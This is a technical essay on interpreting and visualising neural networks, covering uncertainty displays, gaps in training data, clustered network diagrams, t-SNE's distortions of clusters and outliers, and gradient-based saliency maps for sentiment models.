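Tzeng and Ma treat an output near 0 or 1 as certain and an output in the middle as uncertain. But a voxel may get 0.5 either because it contains both brain and fluid or because it comes from a region the network never learned about. More training examples would help only in the second case.

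A network can also be confident about data unlike anything in its training set. Suppose a classifier learned from voxels with z between 0 and 0.4, and its output is f(20(z − 0.2)). The output is 0.88 at z = 0.3, within the training range, and 0.999999 at z = 0.9, far outside it. The sigmoid approaches 1 as z increases, even where there are no training examples. A search for dark blue lines would miss the voxel at z = 0.9, so the gap in the brain data was found partly by luck.

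The softmax, which extends the sigmoid to more than two classes, has the same problems. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) lists overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs and low confidence on familiar but ambiguous inputs as separate failures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the standard ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs, including those based on a classifier's uncertainty, don't really address whether an input is unfamiliar.

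Tzeng and Ma also ran into a purely graphical problem when showing uncertainty on a three-dimensional image of the brain. They used pink and blue for confident outputs and green to yellow for uncertain ones. To draw a smooth surface, the software interpolates, estimating values between neighbouring voxels. If a brain voxel has an output of 0.98 and the voxel next to it, outside the brain, has 0.04, the point halfway between them gets 0.51. Both outputs are confident, but the software colours the point between them as uncertain, so a thin green-to-yellow layer covered the whole brain.

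Their solution was to separate colour from opacity. Each point still gets its opacity from the interpolated value, but it gets its colour from a point one voxel away, in the direction opposite to the one the surface faces. In the example, if the next voxel into the brain has an output of 0.99, the halfway point takes its colour from a value of about 0.985 and becomes pink. The false layer disappears, while larger uncertain regions remain visible.

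However, this also hides real uncertainty in a layer one voxel thick, because the layer now takes its colour from the confident voxels beneath it. This could easily happen at the edge of the brain, where a single voxel often contains two kinds of tissue.

### Choosing data to expose a gap

More recently, researchers have deliberately left gaps in training data to see the effect. In *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime*, Jiang, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small windows of weights across it, to estimate the ratio between two bars in a chart. The test covered ratios from 0.06 to 0.99, but one training set contained only the lower half of the available ratios. The average error was 0.008 for ratios within the training range and grew almost linearly beyond it.

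Across 80 training runs, the error correlated at 0.98 with the average distance between a test ratio and the nearest training ratio. Spreading the training data evenly helped most when there was little of it. With only three groups of training ratios, the average error was 0.073 for evenly spread groups and 0.146 for randomly chosen ones. These experiments support Tzeng and Ma's explanation of the high-z voxels, since the researchers controlled the gap and could measure its effect. They also show why looking for middling outputs isn't enough to find missing data, because the output here is a ratio and a wrong ratio can't be recognised from its value alone.

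Few visualisation tools yet take the user from finding a gap to fixing it. In *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 papers on visualising models and found that 93.8% showed the model's outputs. They suggest future work on tools that connect a diagnosis to changes in the data or the model.

Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) did make that connection in *VISLIX*. Their tool plots the mistakes of an object detector, a program that draws boxes around objects in images, so that similar mistakes appear close together. While examining a detector that finds people, one expert noticed a dense cluster that the software hadn't marked as a group. It contained many pictures of people with horses, and only 32% of the detector's boxes in the cluster were right.

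The experts saved eight groups of mistakes, and Yan and colleagues trained the detector for one more round on training images that resembled them. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both false alarms and missed objects, rose from 0.754 to about 0.788. An extra round on the original training data lowered the score to 0.727, so the improvement came from the choice of images, not the extra training. But Yan and colleagues seem to have tested the detector on the same images in which the mistakes were found, so the gain on new images could be smaller.

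Language models are harder to check because text has no obvious z axis. One solution is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which a person can name. *Less is Enough* (2026) identifies features that a training set doesn't cover and generates examples to activate them. In a test on detecting toxic text, performance rose steadily as the new examples covered 30%, 60%, 90% and finally all of the missing features. Generating more examples for the same features made little difference.

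In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in tests instead of training data. Using features from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, they found 314 concepts missing from all ten benchmarks they examined. One was the assistant explaining why it needs more information. They acknowledge that the method can't find concepts the model doesn't represent, so it misses the most complete gaps in the model's knowledge.

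### The spam filter

Tzeng and Ma's largest example is a spam filter with 82 inputs, one for each term that might appear in an email, and 100 hidden units. They trained it on 400 emails (117 spam) and tested it on 200 (61 spam). The picture uses some of the training spam as its selected data.

| Word | Circle | Tzeng and Ma's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "free", "need" | Large | Important for telling spam from other email |
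| "http" | Red, smaller than "free" and "need" | In almost all the spam, but common in normal email too |
| "problem" | Green, medium | Absent from most spam |
| "information" | Very small | About equally common in both kinds of email |

"Http" is a good example of why size and colour are separate in the picture. But the picture only contains spam, so the user would need a second picture or a word count to confirm that "http" is also common in normal email. The circle for "problem" also doesn't show whether the word counts for or against spam, although the word is absent from most spam, which suggests that it counts against.

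Tzeng and Ma don't give the filter's accuracy on the test emails. A program that called every email "not spam" would be right for 139 of the 200, or 69.5%, so even a fairly high accuracy might be weak evidence that the filter works. The network has 8,300 weights, about 21 for each training email, so it could easily memorise quirks of the training set. Without a test result, readers can't tell whether "free" and "need" indicate spam in general or only in these 117 messages.

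The picture is also very crowded. With 82 inputs and 100 hidden units, there are 8,200 lines between the two layers. If the units are in two straight rows, the lines cross once for each combination of two inputs and two hidden units, or about 16.4 million times. The brain classifier, with 11 inputs and 20 hidden units, has 10,450 crossings.

Hiding the weaker lines helps, but the threshold has to suit the network. The shares at each hidden unit add up to 1, so the average share is 0.09 with 11 inputs and only 0.012 with 82. A threshold of 0.05 might work well for the brain classifier, but it would hide at least three quarters of the lines in the spam filter.

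Tzeng and Ma dealt with this by moving the input circles out of the network and onto a panel, with words that are rare in spam on the left and common ones on the right. The circles keep their sizes and colours, and words are much easier to find. But the panel doesn't show connections, a shortcoming Tzeng and Ma had pointed out in Duch's plots.

### Grouping similar units

*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) says that Tzeng and Ma's method suffers from "serious visual clutter" with large networks. The paper's tool, CNNVis, keeps the connections but draws groups of units instead of single ones.

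To form the groups, CNNVis calculates each unit's average activation for every class of image. If one unit averages 0.9 for trucks, 0.8 for cars and 0.1 for birds, and another averages 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, they probably belong in the same group. A unit that averages 0.1, 0 and 0.7 belongs elsewhere. The tool then bundles connections of similar strength between groups and hides the weak ones. It averages positive and negative weights separately so they don't cancel each other out. If the spam filter had 8 groups of inputs and 10 groups of hidden units, the 8,200 lines would become at most 80 pairs.

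Averages can hide differences within a class. A unit that responds to red trucks and one that responds to blue trucks could have the same average for trucks and end up in the same group. Users can move a unit to another group by hand, but they have to notice the problem first.

Liu and colleagues used CNNVis to compare image classifiers of different widths. The standard network misclassified 11.33% of the test images. A version with four times as many units per layer misclassified 12.33%, although it fitted the training images much better. CNNVis showed that several units in the wider network's early layers responded to almost the same image patches, with very similar activations. An expert concluded that some of them were redundant and that the picture could help him decide which layers to narrow. This overlap is a better reason to remove a unit than a small circle, because it shows which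 other units could do the same work.

Another expert was trying to find out why a network had stopped learning. The picture showed that most weights were negative and that many groups of units had zero activation for every class. These units used a transfer function called ReLU, which passes on positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into 0. Since the inputs to each layer were never negative, negative weights gave negative sums, and the units' activations became 0. Training doesn't update the weights of a unit whose activation is always 0, so these units couldn't recover.

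The expert added a step called batch normalisation, which rescales the sums before they reach the ReLU so that they are no longer mostly negative. The network then trained successfully and reached an average error of 9.43%. He had previously spent a long time working on the problem by printing out numbers during training, and had given up. Three of the experts who helped design the tool also co-wrote the paper, so the team's praise for it isn't independent evidence. The repaired network is stronger evidence, because the picture led to a specific explanation and the fix based on it worked.

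## Plotting how a network represents words and sentences

Tzeng and Ma's spam filter received each word as a separate input, so word order made no difference. But words in a sentence change each other's meaning, as when "not" turns "good" from praise into a complaint. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, asked how a network builds the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its words. Their simplest method was to plot the network's representation at the end of the phrase.

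They trained their models on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. The treebank divides each sentence into its grammatical parts and labels the sentiment of every part, from single words up to the whole sentence, for a total of 215,154 labelled phrases. A sentence containing "not very good", for example, could have separate labels for "good", "very good" and "not very good". The models therefore trained on short phrases as well as whole sentences, so a plotted two-word phrase is similar to their training data.

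Li and colleagues compared a standard recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence both forwards and backwards and combines the results. The embeddings and hidden states have 60 dimensions. A softmax classifier uses the final representation to choose one of five labels, from very negative to very positive, or one of two in an easier version of the task. The accuracies on whole sentences were:

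| Model | Five labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.429 | 0.850 |
| LSTM | 0.469 | 0.870 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.488 | 0.878 |

Even the best model chose the wrong one of five labels for more than half of the sentences. Its representations should separate praise from criticism fairly well, but they are weaker evidence about finer distinctions, such as the one between "bad" and "not bad".

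### Heatmaps of phrases

A heatmap shows the 60 numbers that represent a phrase as a row of coloured bars, one for each dimension. If similar phrases are in adjacent rows, a reader can look for the dimensions that change when a word is added.

Intensifiers such as "a lot", "so much" and "incredibly" strengthened the values of a few dimensions. The patterns for negation were less clear, but some dimensions consistently switched between blue and red when "not" was added to a phrase. Li and colleagues concluded that certain dimensions mark negation "in a manner that was surprisingly localist", meaning that the information is in a few dimensions instead of spread over all 60.

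A few consistent changes among 60 dimensions may be due to chance. If "not" moved each dimension up or down at random, any one dimension would have a one in eight chance, or 2 × (1/2)⁴, of moving the same way in all four pairs of phrases. Seven or eight of the 60 dimensions would then be expected to look consistent. With ten pairs, the expected number falls to about 0.1. A fair test would pick out the dimensions using some phrases and then check them on others.

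Even a reliable change doesn't make something a negation dimension, because "not" also changes the sentiment of the phrase. These invented values show two dimensions that look alike if the heatmap only includes "good" and "not good":

| | good | not good | bad | not bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment dimension | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Negation dimension | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

Negating a negative word helps show whether a dimension represents sentiment or negation. Adding "not" moves a sentiment dimension in opposite directions for "good" and "bad", but moves a negation dimension in the same direction for both. In Li and colleagues' models, a sentiment dimension seems more likely, because the final representation goes straight to a sentiment classifier. Once the representation marks "not good" as negative, the classifier doesn't need a separate record of the "not".

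Later work on negation has mostly looked at directions, which combine many dimensions in fixed proportions. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares the activations of Llama-3.1-8B for pairs of prompts containing "Y" and "not Y". It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. From the early layers onwards, one direction roughly separates the negated phrases from the others. But according to the paper, simple addition along such a direction can't explain how models understand negation.

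*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) goes further by changing the activations. In six open language models, a direction taken from one of four languages (English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese) could add or remove negation in another. In each model, a single sparse autoencoder feature was enough to control whether the meaning was positive or negated, and it responded selectively to negated inputs. Li and colleagues' heatmaps don't show that the dimensions respond only to negation, or that changing them changes the output.

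### How t-SNE places points on a plane

Comparing rows of 60 colours becomes difficult with more than a few phrases. Li and colleagues therefore also used t-SNE, which gives each phrase a point on a plane and tries to keep near neighbours near. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced the method. It starts by turning the distances between the original points x into similarities. For point i, the similarity of point j is:

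p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all the points except i, so the similarities add up to 1. If σ is 1 and a phrase has only two others to compare with, at distances of 1 and 3, their similarities are 0.982 and 0.018.

The value of σᵢ controls how far point i "reaches". The user doesn't set it directly but chooses a perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that each point should have, and the program finds the σᵢ that gives this perplexity:

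Perplexity = 2ᴴ, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

In the example the perplexity is about 1.1, because the nearer phrase has almost all the similarity. If both phrases were equally near, it would be 2. Perplexity is usually set between 5 and 50. A point in a crowded region gets a small σ and an isolated point gets a large one, so t-SNE largely evens out differences in density.

The next step averages the two directions, since i may be a closer neighbour to j than j is to i. For n points:

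pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

The points y on the plane also have similarities, but t-SNE calculates them with a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ,ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

Finally, the program moves the points on the plane to make the q values match the p values as closely as possible. It starts from random positions and takes many small steps to reduce the cost:

C = Σᵢ,ⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

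At each step, pairs that are too far apart for their similarity attract each other, and pairs that are too close repel. Separating true neighbours adds a lot to the loss. For example, a pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01 adds 0.23. Placing distant points close together adds much less, since it only reduces the similarity left for other pairs. t-SNE therefore keeps neighbours together better than it preserves long distances.

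t-SNE uses a different curve for the plane because a plane has too little room for points at a moderate distance. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius around a point makes the surrounding volume 1,024 times as large, but on a plane it makes the area only four times as large. With the same curve, these points would crowd into the middle of the plot. The new curve falls off more slowly, which lets t-SNE place them much further away.

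It also stretches the gaps. In the example, the further phrase has e⁻⁴ times the similarity of the nearer one. If the nearer phrase is at a distance of 1 on the plane, the further one has to be at 10.4 to match this ratio, ignoring the averaging step. So a phrase that is three times as far away in the original space ends up about ten times as far away on the plot.

### "Not good", "not bad" and "though"

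Li and colleagues plotted words and phrases together, with some random words for comparison. "Not good" and "not nice" appeared among the negative words, and "not bad" was also closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. They connected this to markedness, a difference linguists have studied between the two ends of a scale, such as "good" and "bad". "Good" is the neutral end, as in "How good was it?", and negating "bad" doesn't simply produce "good".

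They concluded that the network hadn't just learned a fixed transform for "not", but a very simple fixed transform gives the same result. If a network adds up word scores of +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and −1.5 for "not", then "not good" gets −0.5 and "not bad" gets −2.5, both negative. This network treats "not" as an unpleasant word and doesn't represent negation. The plot therefore rules out a "not" that exactly reverses the sentiment, but not one that always subtracts from the score.

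Comparing the network's softmax outputs for "not bad" and "bad" would help to decide between these explanations, and would not require a plot. "Not bad" should be more negative than "bad" if the network only adds scores, and milder if it has learned how people use the phrase.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measures how close adding "not" is to a fixed shift of the embedding in models that match text with images. It subtracts the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts and compares the differences. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.62, equivalent to an angle of about 52 degrees. The effect of "not" was therefore partly consistent and partly dependent on the concept. The same measurement on Li and colleagues' 60-dimensional representations would test their claim much more directly than t-SNE.

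If "not bad" behaves differently from "not good", the training data could be the cause. The people who labelled the treebank may have found "not bad" lukewarm, in which case the network has learned a real fact about English. Or the treebank may have too few examples of "not" before a negative word for the network to learn its effect. Counting these phrases and looking at their labels is an easy first check.

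A stronger control would be to train the same network on artificial phrases in which "not" always reverses the label, with equal numbers of negated positive and negative words. A second training set would keep only a tenth of the negated negative words. If the asymmetry appears only with the second set, a shortage of examples can cause it. If it appears with both, the network or the training procedure must contribute.

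Whole clauses gave a similar result. Adding "although it had bad acting" or "but it is too long" to "I like the movie" moved the sentence closer to the negative region. Adding a "but" clause to "I hate X" left it very negative, close to where it started. Li and colleagues took this as another sign of negative asymmetry. However, "hate" is a much stronger word than "like", so pairing it with "love" would be fairer. If "hate" scored −3, "like" scored +1 and the added clause moved each sentence 1.5 towards the opposite sentiment, "I like the movie" would end up at −0.5 and "I hate the movie" at −1.5.

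This result also relies on distances across the plot, which t-SNE doesn't preserve well. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers often interpret the distances between clusters in projections that don't preserve them. The observation that "not good" is near negative words is safer, because it depends on which points are neighbours, and t-SNE preserves that better.

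Li and colleagues drew a heatmap with one column per word to show how an LSTM's representation changed as it read two sentences containing "though". The sentences had opposite overall sentiments, and one ended with "interesting" and the other with "boring". The last rows showed the difference between the two sentences' representations after each word.

They considered two ways the network might handle such a sentence. It could retain "though" and give the second clause the same sentiment as the first, or the clauses could compete, with the stronger one dominating. The difference between the sentences shrank when the network processed the final words, which they took as support for the idea that the clauses compete.

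But adding up word scores would also shrink the difference, since "interesting" offsets some of the earlier criticism in one sentence and "boring" offsets some of the praise in the other. An LSTM's memory of the first clause may also fade, whatever words follow. Replacing "though" with "and" would show whether the conjunction matters. Ending both sentences with the same neutral word would show how much the difference shrinks without "interesting" and "boring".

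Li and colleagues also noticed that many dimensions were close to 0 in both sentences, and suggested that some dimensions have no function when a model has too many. This could explain why a larger representation doesn't always improve sentiment classification. But a dimension that is inactive in these two sentences may be active in some of the thousands of others in the treebank.

### How t-SNE can exaggerate clusters

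Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably* that if the data have well-separated clusters and the settings suit the number of points, t-SNE's early exaggeration phase quickly shrinks each cluster into a small ball on the plot. Early exaggeration is a standard trick that multiplies the pᵢⱼ values by a constant in the first steps to strengthen the attraction between neighbours. The standard settings meet the proof's conditions for up to roughly 20,000 points. Two clusters could end up in the same place, but this is very unlikely from a random start.

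t-SNE's settings matter even for simple data. When Linderman and Steinerberger ran it with default settings on points along a straight line, the random starting positions left parts of the line tangled together. With the settings from their analysis, the early phase recovered the line.

Someone reading a plot has the opposite problem, however: they can see clusters on the plane and want to know if the data have them. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that the plot can't reveal how strong the clusters are. They measured strength with the silhouette score. For each point, a is the average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster:

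Silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average silhouette score over all points is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for clusters that barely separate. Bergam and colleagues proved that any clustered dataset has an "impostor", another dataset with exactly the same possible t-SNE plots but a silhouette score as close to 0 as one likes.

This happens because adding a constant c to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator of p(j|i) by exp(−c / 2σᵢ²), so the factor cancels. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. The silhouette score is (3 − 1) / 3 = 0.67. Adding 100 to the squared distances makes them 101 and 109, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.44 and the score drops to 0.04. Since t-SNE uses the same similarities in both cases, its plots can show the same wide gap.

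This is compatible with Linderman and Steinerberger's theorem, because they define a cluster by the similarities pᵢⱼ, which are identical for the impostor. Bergam and colleagues also built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells with 50 measurements each, and its plot was hard to tell apart from the original's. Since the impostor keeps every point's neighbours in the same order of distance, the result doesn't undermine the claim that the nearest words to "not good" are negative. But a wide gap between positive and negative words on the plot doesn't prove that there is a wide gap in the network.

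The plots can also be unstable. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the distances by up to about 1%. Different changes produced strikingly different t-SNE plots. In data with many dimensions, points are often almost the same distance apart. This is probably less true of Li and colleagues' representations, because they have only 60 dimensions and many of the values seem to be near 0.

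In another experiment, 400 points formed two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them. Adding one point at the average of the data destroyed the separation. In so many dimensions, two points are typically about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the centre, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and pulled them together. A PCA plot of the same data still showed both clusters.

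The effect also occurs with text. Bergam and colleagues plotted 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, using representations from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 such points halved the articles' silhouette score on the plot. Li and colleagues' choice of random comparison words could therefore have affected the layout of their plot, particularly if some of the words were close to the average of the phrases.

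t-SNE also tends to hide points that lie far from all the others. Even an isolated point has some similarity to the others, which pulls it towards the rest of the plot. Bergam and colleagues proved that, for large datasets, the gap between one point and all the others can't be much more than 3.3 times the width of the rest of the plot, however extreme the original data. In practice the gap was usually far smaller. In a sample of 5,050 financial records with 50 cases of fraud, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the ordinary records, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate.

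### A plot that led to a discovery

t-SNE can still be useful for studying networks. Rauber and colleagues applied it to the last hidden layer of image classifiers. One of their datasets, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers. When they plotted 2,000 test images, each digit formed two clusters instead of one. They looked at the images and found that one cluster had dark digits on light backgrounds and the other had light digits on dark backgrounds.

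The network was apparently representing a difference unrelated to which digit is in the picture. Rauber and colleagues guessed that removing this difference would make the task easier. They converted every image into a map of its edges, in which a digit's outline is bright whether the digit is light or dark, and retrained the networks. The accuracy of a fully connected network rose by 3.96 percentage points from 77.38%, or 1,030 more correct images. The accuracy of a convolutional network rose by 0.65 points from 93.76%. The double clusters no longer appeared in the new plots.

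The improvement in accuracy doesn't depend on t-SNE, so it can't be an artefact of the plot. It doesn't quite prove the explanation, because an edge map also removes colour and differences in lighting. A more direct test would be to invert the brightness of one image and see whether its representation moves to the other cluster. Still, unlike Li and colleagues' plots, this one led to a guess that produced a measurable gain.

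Rauber and colleagues' plots were also useful for examining individual images. In one plot of training images, the convolutional network had misclassified only two, and one of those had been mislabelled in the dataset.

They also plotted the units themselves, defining the distance between two units as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between their activations over a set of images. Units that rise and fall together are therefore close. They made this plot with multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve long distances as well as short ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the units that best distinguished an 8 from other digits were scattered before training and close together afterwards.

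Their most important warning for readers of Li and colleagues' plots comes from an untrained network. They measured how well a plot separates the classes by the neighbourhood hit, the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours on the plot that belong to the same class:

| Plot | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|
| MNIST, raw images | 89.12% |
| MNIST, last hidden layer before training | 83.78% |
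| MNIST, last hidden layer after training | 98.36% |
| SVHN, last hidden layer before training | 20.94% |
| SVHN, last hidden layer after training | 67% |

On MNIST, a network with random weights produced clear clusters, because images of the same digit look alike and the network preserved some of that likeness. Similarly, a randomised network might place "not good" and "not nice" close together because they share a word. The shared word wouldn't explain a position near "terrible", though, so the phrases' place among the negative words is the more interesting part of Li and colleagues' plot.

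### Checking a projection

Li and colleagues don't report their t-SNE settings or how many times they ran it. Because t-SNE starts from random positions, a reader can't tell whether "not bad" would land among the negative words every time. Running t-SNE ten times at several perplexities would show how often it does. The perplexity also has to suit the number of phrases plotted. With 40 phrases and a perplexity of 30, nearly every phrase counts as a neighbour of every other. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, a popular guide, recommends learning the method on simple cases first, where the reader knows what the plot should look like.

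Comparing plots takes extra care because t-SNE can move whole clusters after a small change in the data. Rauber and colleagues started every plot from the same positions when they followed a network from layer to layer. To follow it during training, they put the activations from all the stages into a single plot.

But repeating t-SNE wouldn't expose an impostor dataset, which gives the same plots every time. Detecting one requires looking at distances in the original space. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) connects all pairs of activations that are closer than some threshold and gradually raises the threshold. Groups that stay separate over a wide range are probably real clusters. In the earlier example, each cluster of the original data forms at a distance of 1 and stays separate until 3, while the impostor's clusters form at 10.05 and merge at 10.44.

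Athreya and Rosen used this on an image classifier with ten classes. At layer 9 the classes soon merged into a single group, but at layer 11 they stayed apart for much longer. They still used PCA to draw the points on a plane, but took the cluster boundaries from the full space. One weakness of the method is that a chain of points between two clusters can connect them early.

A second projection is only useful if it works differently from the first. UMAP is a popular alternative to t-SNE, but *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) cites work showing that the two are closely related, and that changing the exaggeration in t-SNE produces a range of plots that includes UMAP's. Bergam and colleagues' impostor also produced a misleading plot in UMAP. Linderman and Steinerberger similarly warn about using spectral clustering to confirm t-SNE, because t-SNE's early phase can behave almost identically to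 spectral clustering.

PCA is a better choice because it projects the points straight onto a plane, which can bring points closer together but never push them apart. If "not bad" and the positive words are 2 apart on a PCA plot, they are at least 2 apart in the network's 60 dimensions. But clusters that differ in other directions may overlap on the plane, so a PCA plot without a gap doesn't show that the clusters in a t-SNE plot are false.

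## Measuring each word's influence with derivatives

A plot may place a sentence among negative ones without showing which words are responsible. To measure each word's influence, Li and colleagues calculated how much a network's output would change if the numbers in that word's embedding changed very slightly. Ecologists and researchers studying image classifiers had already used derivatives this way.

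### From lead in grass to pixels

In *Neural network models to study relationships between lead concentration in grasses* (1999), Dimopoulos, Chronopoulos and colleagues trained a network to predict the lead content of grass from 30 places in Athens. They gave the network six properties of each place: the distance to the street, the volume of traffic, the wind speed, the height of the buildings, and the density and height of the vegetation. They then took the derivative of the output with respect to each input. The distance to the street had the most influence, followed by the traffic, while the height of the vegetation had the least. This makes sense if most of the lead came from car exhausts.

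For a network like Tzeng and Ma's, with sigmoid units and one hidden layer, the derivative is:

∂O/∂Iᵢ = O(1 − O) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ wⱼₒ Hⱼ(1 − Hⱼ)

The derivative uses the same products of weights as the connection-weight method, but multiplies each one by Hⱼ(1 − Hⱼ), the slope of the sigmoid at the hidden unit's current activation. This slope is 0.25 when the activation is 0.5 and only about 0.01 when the activation is 0.99, so a path through a unit that is almost fully on contributes very little to the derivative.

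Tzeng and Ma described this method in their review of earlier work. A negative derivative means the output rises when the input falls. To get one importance score per input, the user squares the derivatives and adds them up over the data. For the two examples from the small network in the first section, the sums are 0.163² + 0.199² = 0.066 for the first input and 0.196² + 0.127² = 0.055 for the second, so the first input is slightly more important overall.

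Park and Lek (2016) report in *Artificial Neural Networks* that *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, by Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, found the partial-derivatives method the most useful because it gave the most complete results. However, Dimopoulos had helped to develop the method, and there was no known ranking to check the results against.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The paper starts with a simple classifier, in which the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but for images close to a given photograph, its score is approximately a weighted sum of the pixels, with the derivatives as weights. One pass of back-propagation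 gives all the derivatives. The saliency map shows the largest absolute derivative among the three colour channels at each pixel.

The bright pixels in such a map are the ones that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in a competition to draw boxes around objects. They used the brightest and darkest parts of each map as the starting point for a program that separates objects from backgrounds by colour, then drew a box around the result. The boxes had an error of 46.4%, although the network was trained without any boxes. The winning entry, which was trained on boxes, had an error of 29.9%, while the team's own entry from the year before, also trained on boxes, had 50.0%. The maps therefore contain information about where the object is, but the result also depended partly on the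 colour program. The team used that program because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object.

### The score for a word

Li and colleagues replaced the pixels with the numbers in the word embeddings. Let e be the embeddings of the words in a sentence, written as one long list, and let S(e) be the network's score for the right label. Near the actual sentence e₀, the first-order Taylor expansion is:

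S(e) ≈ S(e₀) + w · (e − e₀), where w = ∂S/∂e at e₀

The parts that don't depend on e form a constant, b = S(e₀) − w · e₀, which leaves a weighted sum:

S(e) ≈ w · e + b

The saliency of each dimension is |w|, the absolute value of its derivative. With 60 dimensions per word, the four words of "I hate the movie" have 240 scores, which a heatmap shows with one row per word.

Taking the absolute value removes the direction of the effect, so a word that supports the label can get the same score as one that counts against it. Keeping the sign wouldn't solve this on its own, because the choice of which end of a dimension is positive is arbitrary. The score also ignores the size of the number in the embedding. Suppose a word's embedding is (0.9, 0.1) and the derivatives are −2 and 3. The saliency scores are 2 and 3, so the second dimension looks more important. But the contributions to the weighted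 sum are −2 × 0.9 = −1.8 and 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The first is six times as large in magnitude, and together they lower the label's score by 1.5.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats the derivative multiplied by the input as the natural starting point. This product corresponds to the coefficient multiplied by the value, which people regularly inspect in linear models.

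There is also a discrepancy between Li and colleagues' formula and their pictures. The formula uses the derivative of the class score, but they describe the heatmaps of sentences as showing the derivative of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. If the loss is the usual one for a softmax classifier, −log p, where p is the probability of the right label, then with two labels its derivative is:

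∂L/∂e = −(1 − p) × ∂(S_right − S_wrong)/∂e

If the network gives the right label a probability of 0.6 for one sentence and 0.99 for another, the factor 1 − p is 0.4 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Every word in the second sentence would look forty times less salient than an equally influential word in the first, just because the network is more confident. Words within a sentence can still be compared, but comparisons between sentences or between models are unreliable unless each map has its own scale. A word that raises both scores equally would also disappear from the map. With five labels, the derivative of the loss combines the derivatives of all five scores.

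Simonyan and colleagues avoided this problem by using the class score before the softmax. They had also tried generating typical images of a class by maximising its probability, but the results were worse because a network can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the scores of the others.

### "I hate the movie"

Li and colleagues drew saliency maps of three sentences for their standard recurrent network, their LSTM and their bidirectional LSTM:

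| Sentence | Recurrent network | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate the movie" | Mostly "hate" | Clearer focus on "hate" | Almost nothing but "hate" |
| "I hate the movie that I saw last night" | "Hate", but also too much on irrelevant words | "Hate" stands out | "Hate" stands out |
| "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" | Only the second clause | Mainly the first clause | "Hate the movie" and "plot is interesting" |

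The recurrent network's map for the last sentence gives "hate" almost no saliency, yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues gave the network only "though the plot is interesting", it classified the clause as positive with high confidence. So the first clause must have changed the classification from positive to very negative, despite its low saliency.

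Li and colleagues considered whether this was a case of vanishing gradients. In a recurrent network, the derivative for an early word is a product with one factor for each later word, so it can shrink to nearly zero over a long sentence. They thought the correct answer counted against this explanation, because the network had clearly kept the information from the first clause. They concluded that first derivatives are only a rough approximation and may not be enough for highly non-linear networks.

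But a network can keep the information and lose the derivative. Take a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, where a negative activation stands for a negative sentiment:

hₜ = tanh(3hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

Let x be −3 for "hate", 1 for "interesting" and 0 for every other word. When the network reads "hate", the activation drops to −0.995. The next six words leave it there, since tanh(3 × −0.995) is again about −0.995. "Interesting" raises it only to −0.963, so the sentence ends up clearly negative. Without the first clause, the activation would be tanh(1) = 0.76.

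The derivative for "interesting" is 1 − 0.963² = 0.07. The derivative for "hate" is less than a billionth, because it contains a factor of about 0.03 for each of the six words that leave the activation unchanged. A saliency map would therefore show only "interesting", although "hate" determines the answer.

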